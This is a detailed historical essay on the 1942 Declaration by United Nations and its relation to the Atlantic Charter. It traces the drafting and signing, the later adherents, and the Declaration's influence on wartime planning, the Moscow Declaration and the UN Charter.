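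The Americans then tried to fix the problem by interpretation. The next day Adolf Berle, an Assistant Secretary of State, told each signatory that the main powers thought the last clause could cover free representatives of occupied peoples who had no government. Berle explained in *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Assistant Secretary of State (Berle)* that such groups could adhere only to the Declaration's "principles", because they were not at war and so could not make the pledge against a separate peace. This was strange reasoning to apply to the Free French, who were at war in every practical sense. France finally adhered on 26 December 1944, two months after the three main allies recognised de Gaulle's provisional government.

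### The council that Roosevelt put off

The Declaration nearly came with an institution. On 19 December 1941, alongside the draft Declaration, the State Department produced a separate draft agreement to set up a Supreme War Council with its own staff. Three days earlier, Berle had proposed separate supreme councils for politics, war and economics.

Because Roosevelt wanted to avoid two documents, Hull took three papers to the White House on 27 December: the Declaration, the agreement on the council, and a text that merged them. The new draft of the Declaration also stated that a Supreme War Council was needed to fight the war effectively. Halifax saw the papers first and said the Dominions would probably need a status similar to Britain's. The Americans replied that a council with many members would be unwieldy.

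Two days later Welles suggested a small council. The United States and the British Commonwealth would be full members, and the Soviet Union would take part in matters concerning the countries it was fighting. China and the Netherlands would join as equals when the council discussed areas that directly concerned them. Most of the 26 signatories would have had no seat. According to Savage, Hull did not want the agreement to require the council to create a staff.

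Roosevelt ended the plan by telephone on 31 December, telling Hull that it seemed better to cooperate region by region for the time being, though an overall council might eventually be feasible. *Memoranda by Mr. Savage* notes that nobody took up the draft again. The American and British military chiefs instead created the Combined Chiefs of Staff, on which no other ally had a seat.

The United States and Britain also kept control of supply. On 12 January Oscar Cox, the legal counsel of the Lend-Lease administration, objected to a plan to divide the smaller allies into American and British "protégés" for allocating weapons. He proposed a United Nations Supply Council. Two days later Roosevelt and Churchill approved Anglo-American boards for munitions, shipping and raw materials.

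The Declaration obliged its signatories to cooperate but created no body in which to do so, and some smaller allies had hoped for a larger role in running the war. The Polish ambassador had written to Hopkins on 23 December asking for "visible proof" of close collaboration and for a Polish part in planning the war. By 9 January the Dutch foreign minister, Eelco van Kleffens, was expressing regret at his country's limited role in the new Pacific command.

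### Two days of signing

Roosevelt, Churchill, Litvinov and T. V. Soong, the Chinese foreign minister, signed the Declaration in Roosevelt's study at 10 p.m. on 1 January 1942. Hull had advised waiting a few days to publish it because too few governments would have signed on the first day. He and Roosevelt agreed to date the document 1 January and release it on the 2nd or 3rd.

The other 22 representatives signed in front of Berle and Savage the next day. Most of the representatives of the American republics came together at 11.30, and the Panamanian ambassador, who was ill, came later. The Canadian minister had received authority from Ottawa only by telephone and asked whether that was enough, and Berle said it was. The Polish ambassador drew attention to his government's September statement about the Charter. Everyone had signed by 2.05 p.m.

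Sir Girja Shankar Bajpai, India's representative in Washington, signed for "The Government of India". He later telephoned to say that his instructions were to sign simply as "India", and he authorised Berle to erase the words "Government of", which Berle and Savage did. Berle recorded no reason for the change, but it probably reflected London's worry about the Indian princely states, which "India" was vague enough to include. The Government of India did not rule these states directly, and in the British view only the King could speak for them.

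Denmark's absence also came up. The Norwegian minister told Berle that he had only kindly feelings for the Danes, but that their government had declined to resist while Norway's had chosen to fight. He did not think the two belonged in the same category. Berle answered that Denmark could not have signed in any case because it was not at war.

### What the two pledges required

The promise to use "full resources" bound each government separately and did not specify to whom that government owed the effort. The Declaration also set no measure of full resources, so each government decided for itself what they were. Because the resources could be "military or economic", even an occupied country could have something to offer. Norway's government-in-exile, for example, controlled a large merchant fleet.

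The words "with which such government is at war" did most to limit this pledge, since they meant that no signatory had to declare war on anybody. The Soviet Union had no obligation to help its allies fight Japan, and stayed at peace with it until August 1945. Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania had all declared war on the United States in December 1941, but Congress did not declare war on them until June 1942, and until then Washington could argue that the pledge did not oblige it to fight them.

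The pledge to cooperate was weaker still. The British redraft had called for full coordination of military effort, and the Supreme War Council would have worked out what that meant. Without the council, a government could refuse almost any request and still claim to be cooperating.

The promise not to make a separate peace was the most definite of the three commitments, because a government that left the war on its own would plainly have broken it. Britain and the Soviet Union had exchanged the same promise in July 1941, and now the United States and the smaller allies made it too. Germany, Italy and Japan had also agreed on 11 December 1941 not to make a separate peace with Britain or the United States. Churchill had warned Roosevelt that the Soviet Union might make peace on its own, and the Soviet Union had its own reasons to fear a deal between Germany and the West.

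The pledge not to make a separate peace with "the enemies" was ambiguous. London worried that it could mean the enemies of any signatory, so that all the signatories would have to agree before any of them made peace with Japan. On a narrower reading, each government promised not to desert the allies that were fighting the same enemy. The narrower reading fits the whole text better, since the full-resources pledge already distinguished one signatory's enemies from another's, but the wording allows both.

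The smaller governments that signed gave up the right to make a separate peace, but they did not gain a veto over how the war ended. In practice the great powers decided that. When Italy surrendered in September 1943, General Dwight Eisenhower presented the armistice terms on the authority of the American and British governments and "in the interest of the United Nations". Greece and Yugoslavia, which Italy had invaded, did not sign the armistice.

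### Was the Declaration binding?

Unlike the Atlantic Charter, which Roosevelt and Churchill never signed, the 1942 Declaration was a signed document. It also had a procedure for other governments to join, and the United States government received the new adherences.

The United States and Britain both published the Declaration among their international agreements. The US *Statutes at Large*, the official collection of laws and agreements, prints it in volume 55 at page 1600, under "International Agreements Other Than Treaties". It is number 236 in the Executive Agreement Series, and the same entry includes the Atlantic Charter. In Britain, the Foreign Office's *Joint Declaration by United Nations* (1942) is number 5 in that year's Treaty Series and includes the Charter and the Tripartite Pact as "related documents". Publication in these series is some evidence that officials regarded the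 Declaration as an agreement, but it is not conclusive, because the Charter was printed in both places too and did not become a treaty as a result.

The best argument that the Declaration was binding is its language. "Each Government pledges itself" is a promise, unlike the Charter's "hope" and "desire." The signatories also behaved as if their authority to sign mattered. The Canadian minister asked about his authority, and Bajpai had his signature corrected.

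There are also good arguments that the pledges were not legally binding. The text is titled a declaration and has no provision for ratification, withdrawal or disputes. "Full resources" and "cooperate" are so loose that it is hard to imagine a court applying them. Britain's failure to replace "Governments" with "high contracting parties", the usual phrase in formal treaties, is weaker evidence. The British wanted the phrase so that the King could issue the authority to sign, which would have covered the princely states, and Canada objected to it. The two governments do not seem to have been arguing about whether the pledges would bind.

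The Declaration appears to have been a binding executive agreement with three obligations. The promise not to make a separate peace was fairly precise, but the other two left nearly everything to the signatories' discretion. The preamble endorsed the Charter's principles as shared hopes, without making them obligations.

Roosevelt's reasons for not going to the Senate have to be inferred, but time was probably one of them. He had a text ready to sign 18 days after the first draft, while a treaty would have needed a debate and a two-thirds vote, and the Senate's rejection of the League had shown that such a vote could fail. He also had a respectable constitutional case. In its declarations of war in December 1941, Congress had pledged "all of the resources of the country" to victory, so the Declaration's full-resources pledge added little to what Congress had already approved. The president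 could decide on armistices as commander-in-chief, and any final peace treaty would still have to go to the Senate.

This case depended on the pledges being about the war. A promise to join a permanent organisation, or to use force on its behalf after victory, would have been much harder to make without Senate approval.

### Later adherents

Twenty-one more governments joined between June 1942 and March 1945. The dates come from a 1950 US government compilation, which the Jewish Virtual Library's *Declaration by the United Nations* reproduces.

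| Year | Governments and dates of adherence |
|---|---|
| 1942 | Mexico (5 June), Philippines (10 June), Ethiopia (28 July) |
| 1943 | Iraq (16 January), Brazil (8 February), Bolivia (27 April), Iran (10 September), Colombia (22 December) |
| 1944 | Liberia (26 February), France (26 December) |
| 1945 | Ecuador (7 February), Peru (11 February), Chile and Paraguay (12 February), Venezuela (16 February), Uruguay (23 February), Turkey (24 February), Egypt (27 February), Saudi Arabia, Lebanon and Syria (1 March) |

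The clause on joining required material assistance, and some early adherents gave a good deal of it. Brazil sent an infantry division to Italy, and Mexico sent a fighter squadron to the Philippines.

Iran had more to gain than most. British and Soviet troops had occupied the country since August 1941, and its government wanted assurances that they would leave. When Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin met in Tehran in late 1943, American and Iranian officials wanted them to issue a statement on Iran. The State Department's *Suggested Draft Declaration* cited all four governments' adherence to the 1942 Declaration. The three leaders signed a statement supporting Iran's independence and territorial integrity. Iran's signature of the 1942 Declaration allowed it to make its request as an ally, though it did not oblige the three leaders to agree.

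Only ten governments joined in the first three years. Eleven joined in the 23 days from 7 February to 1 March 1945.

### The deadline of 1 March 1945

At Yalta the three leaders agreed to invite to San Francisco the governments that had already signed the Declaration (the "United Nations" as they existed on 8 February) and any "Associated Nations" that declared war on the common enemy by 1 March. The Associated Nations were countries that had helped the allies without joining the war. For this purpose the leaders counted eight of them (Chile, Ecuador, Egypt, Iceland, Paraguay, Peru, Uruguay and Venezuela) and added Turkey.

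The six South American countries on this list embarrassed Roosevelt. He explained at Yalta that Welles had told them three years earlier that they could break off relations with Germany without declaring war. They had followed American advice and now risked exclusion for it. Roosevelt had written to their presidents about a month before the conference to urge them to declare war, which is why Ecuador could adhere while the leaders were still negotiating. Stalin was less sympathetic to latecomers, and distinguished between countries that had really fought and others that had wavered and speculated on being on the winning side.

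Governments responded quickly to the deadline. Turkey declared war on 23 February and signed the Declaration the next day. Saudi Arabia, Syria and Lebanon, which were not on the Yalta list, also signed in time and later received invitations. The requirement was now to declare war by a certain date, rather than to help win it. Few of these governments could contribute much to a war in Europe that had ten weeks left.

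Joining still carried risks in some countries. The Egyptian prime minister, Ahmad Maher, announced the declaration of war to parliament on 24 February, and an assassin shot him dead in the building the same day. Iceland, which had no army, refused to declare war and received no invitation.

### Founding members, and the case of Poland

Article 3 of the UN Charter gave original membership to states that signed and ratified the Charter and had either taken part in the San Francisco Conference or "previously signed the Declaration by United Nations". Of the 47 governments that had signed the Declaration, 46 were at the conference and would have qualified anyway. Only Poland, which was not there, needed its signature on the Declaration to qualify.

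Poland signed in January 1942 through its government-in-exile in London. By early 1945 a Soviet-backed committee in Lublin had become a second Polish government, which Moscow recognised that January. Britain and the United States still recognised the London government. At Yalta the three leaders agreed that the Soviet-backed government should add democratic leaders from Poland and abroad, and that all three powers would then recognise it. The three powers had not agreed on its members when the San Francisco Conference opened on 25 April. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, wanted to invite the existing Soviet-backed government in Warsaw. The Americans and British refused, so Poland had no delegation.

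Signing the 1942 Declaration kept a place for Poland as a state in the United Nations, but it did not help the Polish government in London that had signed. The delegates left a space for Poland's signature on the UN Charter. On 28 June 1945, two days after the conference ended, a coalition government took office in Warsaw, with communists and their allies in most of the important posts. Britain and the United States recognised it on 5 July and withdrew recognition from the government in London. The Warsaw government signed the Charter on 15 October, nine days before the Charter took effect.

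The same rule allowed India and the Philippines to become founding members of the United Nations before they were independent. Both had signed the Declaration and so received invitations. India was still under British rule in 1945, and the Philippines did not become independent of the United States until 1946.

Four founding members got in without having signed:

- Ukraine and Belarus were Soviet republics. Stalin had asked for extra seats, and at Yalta Roosevelt and Churchill promised to support these two.
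- Argentina declared war only on 27 March 1945, almost four weeks after the deadline. The other Latin American countries wanted it admitted, and the conference invited it on 30 April. Molotov objected that the delegates were letting in Argentina while keeping out Poland, which had fought from the first day of the war.
- Denmark received its invitation on 5 June, a month after its liberation.

Signing the Declaration was a reliable way into the UN, but the great powers and the conference could let governments in by other routes when they had political reasons to do so.

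A country that missed founding membership had to apply under Article 4, which requires a recommendation from the Security Council. Any permanent member of the Council can veto an applicant. Iceland had to wait only until November 1946 to join. Ireland and Portugal, which had been neutral, also applied in 1946, but the Soviet Union vetoed them and they did not join until December 1955.

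## How did postwar planners use the two documents between 1942 and 1945?

Postwar planners quoted the Atlantic Charter's aims and phrases in agreements that went further than the Charter had. The 1942 Declaration gave them a ready-made list of members and a promise of united action that they could extend from the war to the peace. The UN Charter of 1945 names the 1942 Declaration and the Moscow Declaration of October 1943 but not the Atlantic Charter, though the two charters share some wording.

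### The planning mandate

Leo Pasvolsky, Hull's special assistant, proposed a new organisation for postwar planning on 12 September 1941, about four weeks after the Charter came out. Welles drafted a letter to Roosevelt about the proposal in October. Hull signed a new version on 22 December, and Roosevelt returned it on the 28th with the words "I heartily approve". Roosevelt had received the State Department's latest drafts of the 1942 Declaration the day before.

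According to O'Sullivan's *Sumner Welles, Postwar Planning and the Quest for a New World Order*, the Charter had made it easier to discuss postwar planning. But Pearl Harbor probably did more to win Roosevelt's approval for the committee. He had been reluctant to discuss postwar matters while the United States was neutral, and he agreed to the committee three weeks after the attack.

Welles used the Charter more boldly than the President did. In a speech at Woodrow Wilson's tomb on 11 November 1941, he linked it to Wilson's Fourteen Points, the American peace programme of 1918. He also called for the United States to take part in a new international organisation, a proposal Roosevelt had struck out of the draft Charter three months earlier.

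In the first days of January 1942, as governments were signing the Declaration, the State Department researcher Harley Notter compiled a memorandum on official statements of postwar policy. O'Sullivan describes the Charter, the Declaration and Roosevelt's "Four Freedoms" (freedom of speech and worship, and freedom from want and fear) as guideposts for the planners, and they were only that. In October 1942, Welles's subcommittee outlined an international organisation with an executive committee of four great powers, a general council of all members, an international police force and many specialised agencies. Welles thought it met many of the Charter's requirements because it promised security and better living standards, but nobody could have worked out the design from the Charter's eight points.

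Planners put the Declaration to more practical use. In March 1942 Welles suggested a "United Nations authoritative body" that might start meeting before the war ended, because he thought Wilson had been wrong to wait until the fighting stopped to settle the shape of the peace. By early April his subcommittee was planning a "United Nations Authority" made up of all the countries fighting the Axis. Roosevelt connected the two documents publicly in a message on the Charter's first anniversary, reproduced by NATO. He recalled that a year earlier the nations resisting the Axis had been fighting alone or in small groups, and said they had now formed "a great union of humanity".

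British planners used similar language. Eden sent the War Cabinet a "United Nations Plan" in January 1943. Two months later Jebb wrote that the Charter's principles would be "the basis of any international world order after the war".

### How Article VII created a duty to negotiate

The first binding use of the Charter concerned trade, the issue on which Roosevelt and Churchill had disagreed most. Under the Lend-Lease Act, the president could accept repayment for American supplies in money, in goods or in "any other direct or indirect benefit" that satisfied him. Britain could not pay in full, so the State Department asked for a commitment on trade policy instead. This request led to Article VII of the *Agreement between the Governments of the United Kingdom and the United States* (UK Foreign Office, 1942), which Halifax and Welles signed on 23 February 1942.

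The first part of Article VII covers the final settlement, which the two governments put off until they knew how much aid Britain had received. The terms must not burden commerce between the two countries, and they "shall include provision for agreed action" to expand production and employment, eliminate "all forms of discriminatory treatment in international commerce", and reduce tariffs and other trade barriers. The action must also aim, in general, at "all the economic objectives" of the Atlantic Charter. The second part requires the two governments to begin talks "at an early convenient date" on how to achieve these aims, by themselves and with other like-minded governments.

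This reversed much of the bargain over point four of the Charter. Churchill had persuaded Roosevelt to remove "without discrimination" and add "with due respect for their existing obligations". Six months later, the text mentioned discrimination again and left out the words about existing obligations. Britain got some protection in return. The action had to be "agreed", the talks would take account of "governing economic conditions", and American tariffs were now open to negotiation along with imperial preference.

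The Charter's trade clause had promised only that the two governments would "endeavor" to widen access to trade, and neither owed the other anything if it failed. Article VII made the same aims part of the terms for supplies that Britain was already using. It also required the two governments to discuss the trade clause, however each interpreted it.

Article VII did not require Britain and the United States to reach agreement. Churchill later told Parliament that he had accepted it only after Roosevelt assured him that Britain was no more committed to abolishing imperial preference than the United States was to abolishing its high tariffs. Article VII called for early talks, but British and American officials did not hold their main round in Washington until September 1943, nineteen months after the signing. Still, Hull, who had failed in September 1941 to get even a press statement clarifying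 point four, now had a binding agreement that favored his position.

The British government willingly publicised the agreement's link to the Charter. The agreement refers to the Charter only as the "Joint Declaration", but the government used its popular name, the Atlantic Charter, when it summarised Article VII for the House of Commons the next day (Hansard, 1942).

The State Department then used Article VII as a model. The Soviet version, reproduced in Seventeen Moments' *Lend-Lease Agreement*, adds that the Soviet Union had adhered to the "basic principles" of the Charter on 24 September 1941. The U.S. government's *Report to the 78th Congress on Lend-Lease Operations* lists identical agreements with Britain, Belgium, Poland, the Netherlands, Greece, Czechoslovakia, Norway and Yugoslavia. Australia and New Zealand accepted the same principles. Roosevelt sent China's master agreement to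 Congress in the *Fifth Report to Congress on Lend-Lease Operations*, which included a chapter called "Lend-Lease and the Peace". Canada, which took no Lend-Lease aid, agreed to the principles of Article VII in an exchange of notes on 30 November 1942. By the end of that year, 13 governments had accepted, in agreements with Washington, principles that Britain and the United States had earlier said only that they would try to follow.

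The wartime conferences on food and relief borrowed less from the two documents. The United Nations yearbook lists the food conference at Hot Springs, Virginia, in May and June 1943, as the first of several on special problems before a general organisation existed. The delegates declared that the world could achieve "freedom from want of food". This recalls point six of the Charter, but the phrase may have come directly from Roosevelt, who had spoken of freedom from want in January 1941. The agreement of 9 November 1943 that created the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration (UNRRA) drew on the Declaration's membership. The parties to the agreement were "Governments or Authorities" that belonged to the United Nations or were associated with them. Litvinov had been unable to accept "or authorities" in January 1942 without asking Moscow, but in the UNRRA agreement the same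 words allowed de Gaulle's French Committee of National Liberation to sign.

### The draft United Nations Protocol

In 1943 the State Department tried to create a working institution based on both documents. Welles's letter *The Acting Secretary of State to the President*, sent on 11 August, enclosed a "United Nations Protocol for the War and Transition Period" with 13 articles and two annexes. Roosevelt had first received a copy of the protocol by about 19 June.

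The preamble said that the United Nations wished "to give immediate and practical effect" to the principles of the Atlantic Charter. Article 1 extended the united action that governments had pledged for the war to "the organization and maintenance of the peace". Under Article 2, the signatories agreed that a permanent international organisation "shall be established", and set up a Provisional United Nations Council to serve until it was ready. They would cooperate in carrying out the council's measures "until permanent world peace is established", a phrase Roosevelt added by hand.

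The council was to represent all parties to the 1942 Declaration, along with the "associated" nations that had not joined the war. It would have 11 members. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China would each have a seat, and regional groups would elect the rest:

- two members for Europe,
- two for the Americas,
- one for the Far East,
- one for the Near and Middle East and Africa,
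- one for the British Dominions.

Decisions needed the votes of two thirds of the members present. All four great powers had to be among them, unless one had said beforehand that it would abstain, so each of the four had a veto.

An annex listed the 32 governments that had signed the Declaration by then, with India in square brackets, and 11 associated nations. France was missing because it had not signed. Three of the associated nations (Iran, Colombia and Liberia) adhered to the Declaration over the next seven months. The other eight were the same eight that Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin counted as associated at Yalta in 1945. The State Department was therefore using the Declaration to decide who belonged in a peace organisation 18 months before the three leaders did.

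Article 6 gave the council two jobs. It would draw up a plan for the permanent organisation and, "pending the establishment of a wider and permanent system of general security", take responsibility for security in each region once the military authorities there were ready to hand over. The quoted phrase comes from the Charter, where it defined how long aggressors would have to stay disarmed but left open who would keep the peace meanwhile. The protocol used it to define the term of office of a council with members, voting rules and the power to set up a secretariat.

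The protocol would have become binding only after 20 states, including all four great powers, had ratified it. In the United States, ratification would probably have meant asking the Senate to approve an international organisation during the war.

Roosevelt asked for a shorter version of the protocol. The result, dated 14 August, is in Pasvolsky's *The Secretary of State's Special Assistant (Pasvolsky) to the Secretary of State*. It reduced the protocol to a list of propositions and allowed a council of seven to 11 members. It did not mention the Atlantic Charter or repeat its phrase about general security, but it still drew the council from the governments that had signed the 1942 Declaration. The drafters found the list of members more useful than the statement of principles.

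Pasvolsky argued for a provisional body in an accompanying memorandum. He feared that the ties among the United Nations would loosen toward the end of the war. Washington had been setting up separate arrangements for food, relief and money on its own initiative, and he saw "accumulating evidence" that large and small countries alike were uneasy about this. A single agency would let them take part from the start and would test how far Moscow would cooperate. He thought such an agency would succeed only if governments gave it concrete tasks and enough authority to carry them out, instead of broad general powers. He admitted that it would be hard to win public support at home for a comprehensive agency, so he suggested that member governments ratify each of its plans separately.

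In July the British had proposed a different body, Eden's "United Nations Commission for Europe", which would have supervised the armistices and handled relief, transport and other economic problems. Its steering committee would have consisted of Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and, "if she recovers her greatness", France. A State Department subcommittee accepted the need for allied bodies to supervise surrender, but warned that Americans would react badly if their government took on long-term commitments in Europe "under the guise of making a settlement with the enemy". The same objection could have been made to the protocol, which also extended wartime cooperation into the peace, though openly.

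Governments never adopted the protocol. Its regional groups were Welles's idea, and Pasvolsky argued against a regional foundation in a memorandum that went to Roosevelt in the same packet. The plan lost its main supporter when Welles resigned later that month. Pasvolsky had also recommended that the four great powers first issue a declaration, which they did, and that the protocol follow "as rapidly as possible".

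### From the 1942 pledges to the Moscow Declaration

Pasvolsky told Roosevelt that the four-power declaration should be "an extension of the pledges" that the same powers had made in the 1942 Declaration. The preamble of the draft that Welles enclosed cites the 1942 Declaration and repeats the limit that had protected the Soviet Union from having to fight Japan. Under the draft's first point, the four powers' united action, "pledged for the prosecution of the war", would continue for "the organization and maintenance of peace and security".

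The second point extends the promise not to make a separate peace by committing powers "at war with a common enemy" to act together in all matters of surrender and disarmament. This wording removed the ambiguity that had worried British officials in December 1941. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union would have to deal with Germany together, but Moscow gained no say over peace with Japan while it stayed out of that war.

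In the fourth point, the four powers went further than the Charter or the 1942 Declaration. They recognised the need for "a general international organization", to be set up "at the earliest practicable date", based on the sovereign equality of all nations and open to all of them.

Some American planners thought a declaration was too weak. Norman Davis, who chaired the subcommittee on security, insisted on an agreement, but his colleagues overruled him. Welles also preferred an agreement and proposed giving that title to a text that looked like a declaration, an idea one State Department colleague dismissed as impossible. Myron Taylor, a former head of U.S. Steel who sat on the planning committee, put the objection most fully in *Mr. Myron C. Taylor to President Roosevelt*. He did not think "a mere declaration of American sentiment" would be adequate. Other countries could not tell whether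 the United States would join a world organisation, and its failure to join the League gave them good reason to doubt it. He wanted a four-power pact that the Senate would ratify while the war was still on, when he thought Americans would be most willing to accept one.

Hull took the American draft of the declaration to Moscow, where it became the U.S. State Department's *Conference Document No. 3*. Hull, Eden, Molotov and the Chinese ambassador, Foo Ping-sheung, signed the final version on 30 October 1943. The *Moscow Declaration on General Security* kept the preamble's reference to the 1942 Declaration and, with small changes, the points on united action and a general international organisation.

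The changes mostly made the text looser. The organisation would be open to all "peace-loving states" rather than all nations, a restriction that recalls the "peace-loving peoples" in point eight of the Charter. The signed version dropped a proposed commission of military advisers. The August draft had allowed the four powers to use their forces inside other states only for the declaration's purposes, and only after "joint consultation and agreement". The signed version kept the limit on purposes but required only consultation, and the clause applied only after the war. The text on arms became more inclusive. The August draft had mentioned only the four powers, but in the version in the United Nations yearbook they promised to work with "other members of the United Nations" on a general agreement to regulate armaments.

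Even the famous fourth point is a weaker commitment than its reputation suggests. In it the four governments "recognize the necessity" of an organisation, whereas the protocol's signatories would have agreed that one "shall be established". But the first point promised united action to organise the peace, and together the two points amount to the four powers' first joint promise to create a general international organisation.

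Taylor's worry about the Senate eased within a week. On 5 November the Senate voted 85 to 5 for the Connally Resolution, which copied the Moscow Declaration's fourth point almost word for word. The resolution also stated that any treaty to create the organisation would need the usual two-thirds vote, so the Senate could still reject one.

### The Charter's political points in later agreements

Governments also cited the Charter on territory and self-government, though with less effect on the design of the UN. In May 1942, Britain and the Soviet Union based a 20-year treaty of alliance on it and promised not to seek territorial gains. But the treaty did not settle what the Charter's words meant. In a note of early 1943 that Welles included in his packet for Roosevelt, Churchill wrote that the Russians "no doubt" read the promise as letting them claim their frontier of June 1941, subject to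 their agreement with Poland.

At the Moscow Conference, the British proposed another declaration, on joint responsibility for Europe. The draft, in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the British Delegation to the Moscow Conference* (1943), affirms that each people is free to choose "its form of government and way of life". This is close to the Charter's third point but adds the condition that the people must equally respect the rights of others. The conference did not adopt the draft.

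Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin returned to the Charter's third point at Yalta in February 1945, in their declaration on liberated Europe. The American Historical Association's *What Shall Be Done about Japan after Victory?* (1945) quotes their reaffirmation of "our faith in the principles of the Atlantic Charter" and "our pledge in the Declaration by the United Nations". The words "faith" and "pledge" are accurate, because the three governments had pledged themselves in the Declaration but had only expressed a belief in the Charter's principles.

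### The "pending" clause and Article 106

The Moscow Declaration also kept the Charter's idea of a transition. Its fifth point covered what the four powers would do "pending" the return of law and order and the start of "a system of general security". The August draft had used the phrase "a general system of security", so the final wording was closer to the Charter's.

| Text | What the world was waiting for | Who would act in the meantime |
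|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Charter, point eight (August 1941) | "A wider and permanent system of general security" | Not stated |
| Draft protocol, Article 6 (August 1943) | The same | A provisional council of 11 members |
| Draft four-power declaration, point five (August 1943) | Law and order, and "a general system of security" | The four powers, acting jointly |
| Moscow Declaration, point five (October 1943) | Law and order, and "a system of general security" | The four powers, consulting each other and, when necessary, other United Nations |
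| UN Charter, Article 106 (June 1945) | Agreements giving the Security Council armed forces | The four powers and France, consulting each other and, when necessary, other UN members |

The clause from the Moscow Declaration reached the San Francisco conference through the Dumbarton Oaks proposals, which The Oregon Statesman (1944) printed that October. The proposals open by proposing an organisation "under the title of the United Nations", and their chapter on transitional arrangements refers to the declaration's fifth point. The delegates at San Francisco added France to the provision and made it Article 106 of the UN Charter.

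Article 106 requires the five powers to consult on any joint action needed to keep the peace until the Security Council has its own forces, which member states were supposed to provide through special agreements under Article 43. This is recognisably the transition Roosevelt described to Welles in August 1941, but with five policemen instead of two, acting on behalf of an existing organisation. No state has ever concluded an Article 43 agreement, so the transition has never formally ended.

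Article 26 of the UN Charter also reuses a phrase from the Moscow Declaration, whose preamble refers to maintaining peace with "the least diversion of the world's human and economic resources for armaments". The article repeats these words in a slightly different order and makes the Security Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments. In point eight of the Atlantic Charter, the two governments had offered to help lighten "the crushing burden of armaments", but they had not made any particular body responsible for doing so.

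### What the UN Charter kept from the Atlantic Charter

| Atlantic Charter | Closest provision in the UN Charter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No territorial or other gains | None; Article 2(4) bans force against a state's territorial integrity | Dropped as a promise, partly covered by a general rule |
| 2. No border changes against the wishes of the people concerned | Article 76, on trust territories only | Much narrower |
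| 3. Right to choose a form of government; self-government restored | Articles 1(2) and 55, on the self-determination of peoples; Article 73, on developing self-government | Broader principle, but no promise to restore lost self-government |
| 4. Equal access to trade and raw materials | Article 76, on trust territories only | Much narrower |
| 5. Cooperation on labour standards, economic advancement and social security | Articles 55 and 56, and the Economic and Social Council | Stronger |
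| 6. Peace within secure borders, and freedom from fear and want | Articles 1(1) and 2(4); Article 55 on living standards | Substance kept, phrase dropped |
| 7. Freedom of the seas | None | Dropped |
| 8. No use of force; aggressors disarmed; a system of general security; lighter armaments | Articles 2(4), 26 and 39 to 51 | Much stronger, except on disarming aggressors |

The UN Charter went furthest beyond the Atlantic Charter on the use of force. Point eight of the Atlantic Charter states Roosevelt and Churchill's belief that all nations must come to abandon force. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter obliges all members to refrain from the threat or use of force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. The Security Council can order sanctions or military action to deal with a threat to the peace, while the Atlantic Charter had only assumed that some such system would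 eventually exist. The UN Charter omits the demand that aggressors disarm, but Article 107 leaves the allies free to take whatever action they had authorised against their wartime enemies.

The UN Charter also strengthened point five, which the War Cabinet had added. The 1941 text expressed only a "desire" for collaboration, but in Article 56 all UN members "pledge themselves" to take joint and separate action for higher living standards, full employment and economic and social progress. The UN Charter omitted the phrases "labour standards" and "social security", but it created a council to work on economic and social matters.

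The points on borders and trade survived most literally in the chapter on trusteeship, which covers territories that the UN would supervise until they were ready for self-government or independence. Article 76 requires the trustees to take account of "the freely expressed wishes of the peoples concerned", the exact words of the Atlantic Charter's second point. It also promises equal treatment in commercial matters to all UN members and their nationals. The drafters could be specific here because trusteeship covered only a few territories, and no government had to place its own colonies under it. For the rest of the world, the UN Charter does not require the consent of the people living in a territory before its borders change, or promise equal access to trade. Trade was probably easier to leave out because the governments that had accepted Article VII were already discussing it separately.

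Two of the Atlantic Charter points missing from the UN Charter concerned the conduct of particular powers. One was a promise by Britain and the United States to seek no gains from a single war, which would have looked odd in a permanent constitution. The other was freedom of the seas, which had mattered greatly in August 1941, when German submarines were sinking ships in the Atlantic.

The UN Charter took its concern with human rights from the 1942 Declaration, which had named them only once. The Charter refers to them in seven places and makes promoting respect for them one of the organisation's purposes. It does not name religious freedom, which Roosevelt had worked to get Litvinov to accept in the Declaration. Members promise only to promote rights and freedoms for everyone "without distinction as to race, sex, language, or religion".

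## To whom did the Charter's promises apply?

The third point of the Atlantic Charter, on the right of "all peoples" to choose their form of government, makes no exceptions. Yet Britain ruled hundreds of millions of people who had not chosen its government. The Soviet Union, which endorsed the Charter within six weeks, had annexed eastern Poland in 1939 and Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940.

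The Charter does not define a people. On 9 September 1941 Jack Beattie, a Labour member of the Northern Ireland parliament, asked the prime minister there, J. M. Andrews, whether his government accepted the clause on sovereign rights. Andrews said that he agreed with the whole Charter, particularly the promise that borders would not change against the wishes of the people concerned. Beattie was glad to hear it and hoped that north and south would live happily together after the war. Andrews replied, "I entirely disagree with your interpretation of clause 3." The exchange appears in *Dokumente über die gegnerischen Kriegsziele* (1942), a German law journal's collection of documents on Allied war aims. Both men could quote the Charter because it did not settle whether the people concerned were those of Northern Ireland or of the whole island.

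### Churchill's reading and Roosevelt's

The first official comments interpreted the Charter broadly. Hull told reporters on 14 August that its principles were "universal in their practical application". The next day Attlee told the West African Students' Union in London that he believed they would apply "to all the peoples of the world". But Leo Amery, the Secretary of State for India and Burma, wrote in his diary that Britain would "pay dearly in the end for all this fluffy flapdoodle". Reeves quotes the remark in *‘Free and Equal Partners in Your Commonwealth’*, a study of how colonial politicians used the Charter.

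Churchill interpreted the Charter for the House of Commons on 9 September, in a speech printed in Hansard. He said neither party to a joint statement should put "special or strained interpretations" on it without consulting the other, so he would say only what the Charter did not do. It did not specify how its principles would apply to each case after the war, and it did not qualify existing British policy on India, Burma or the rest of the Empire. He said the two leaders had "primarily" been thinking at the Atlantic meeting of the European nations "now under the Nazi yoke". Self-government under the British Crown was "quite a separate problem", and Britain's declarations about it were already "complete in themselves".

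Churchill did not quite say that the Charter excluded the colonies, though many people took him to mean that. The word "primarily" left some room for including them, and he also called British colonial policy "entirely in harmony" with the ideals behind the Charter. He was claiming that Britain could satisfy the principle by its own methods and in its own time. Later in the same speech he promised independence to Syria, which like Burma was outside Europe but was under French rule, and said that the process need not wait for the end of the war.

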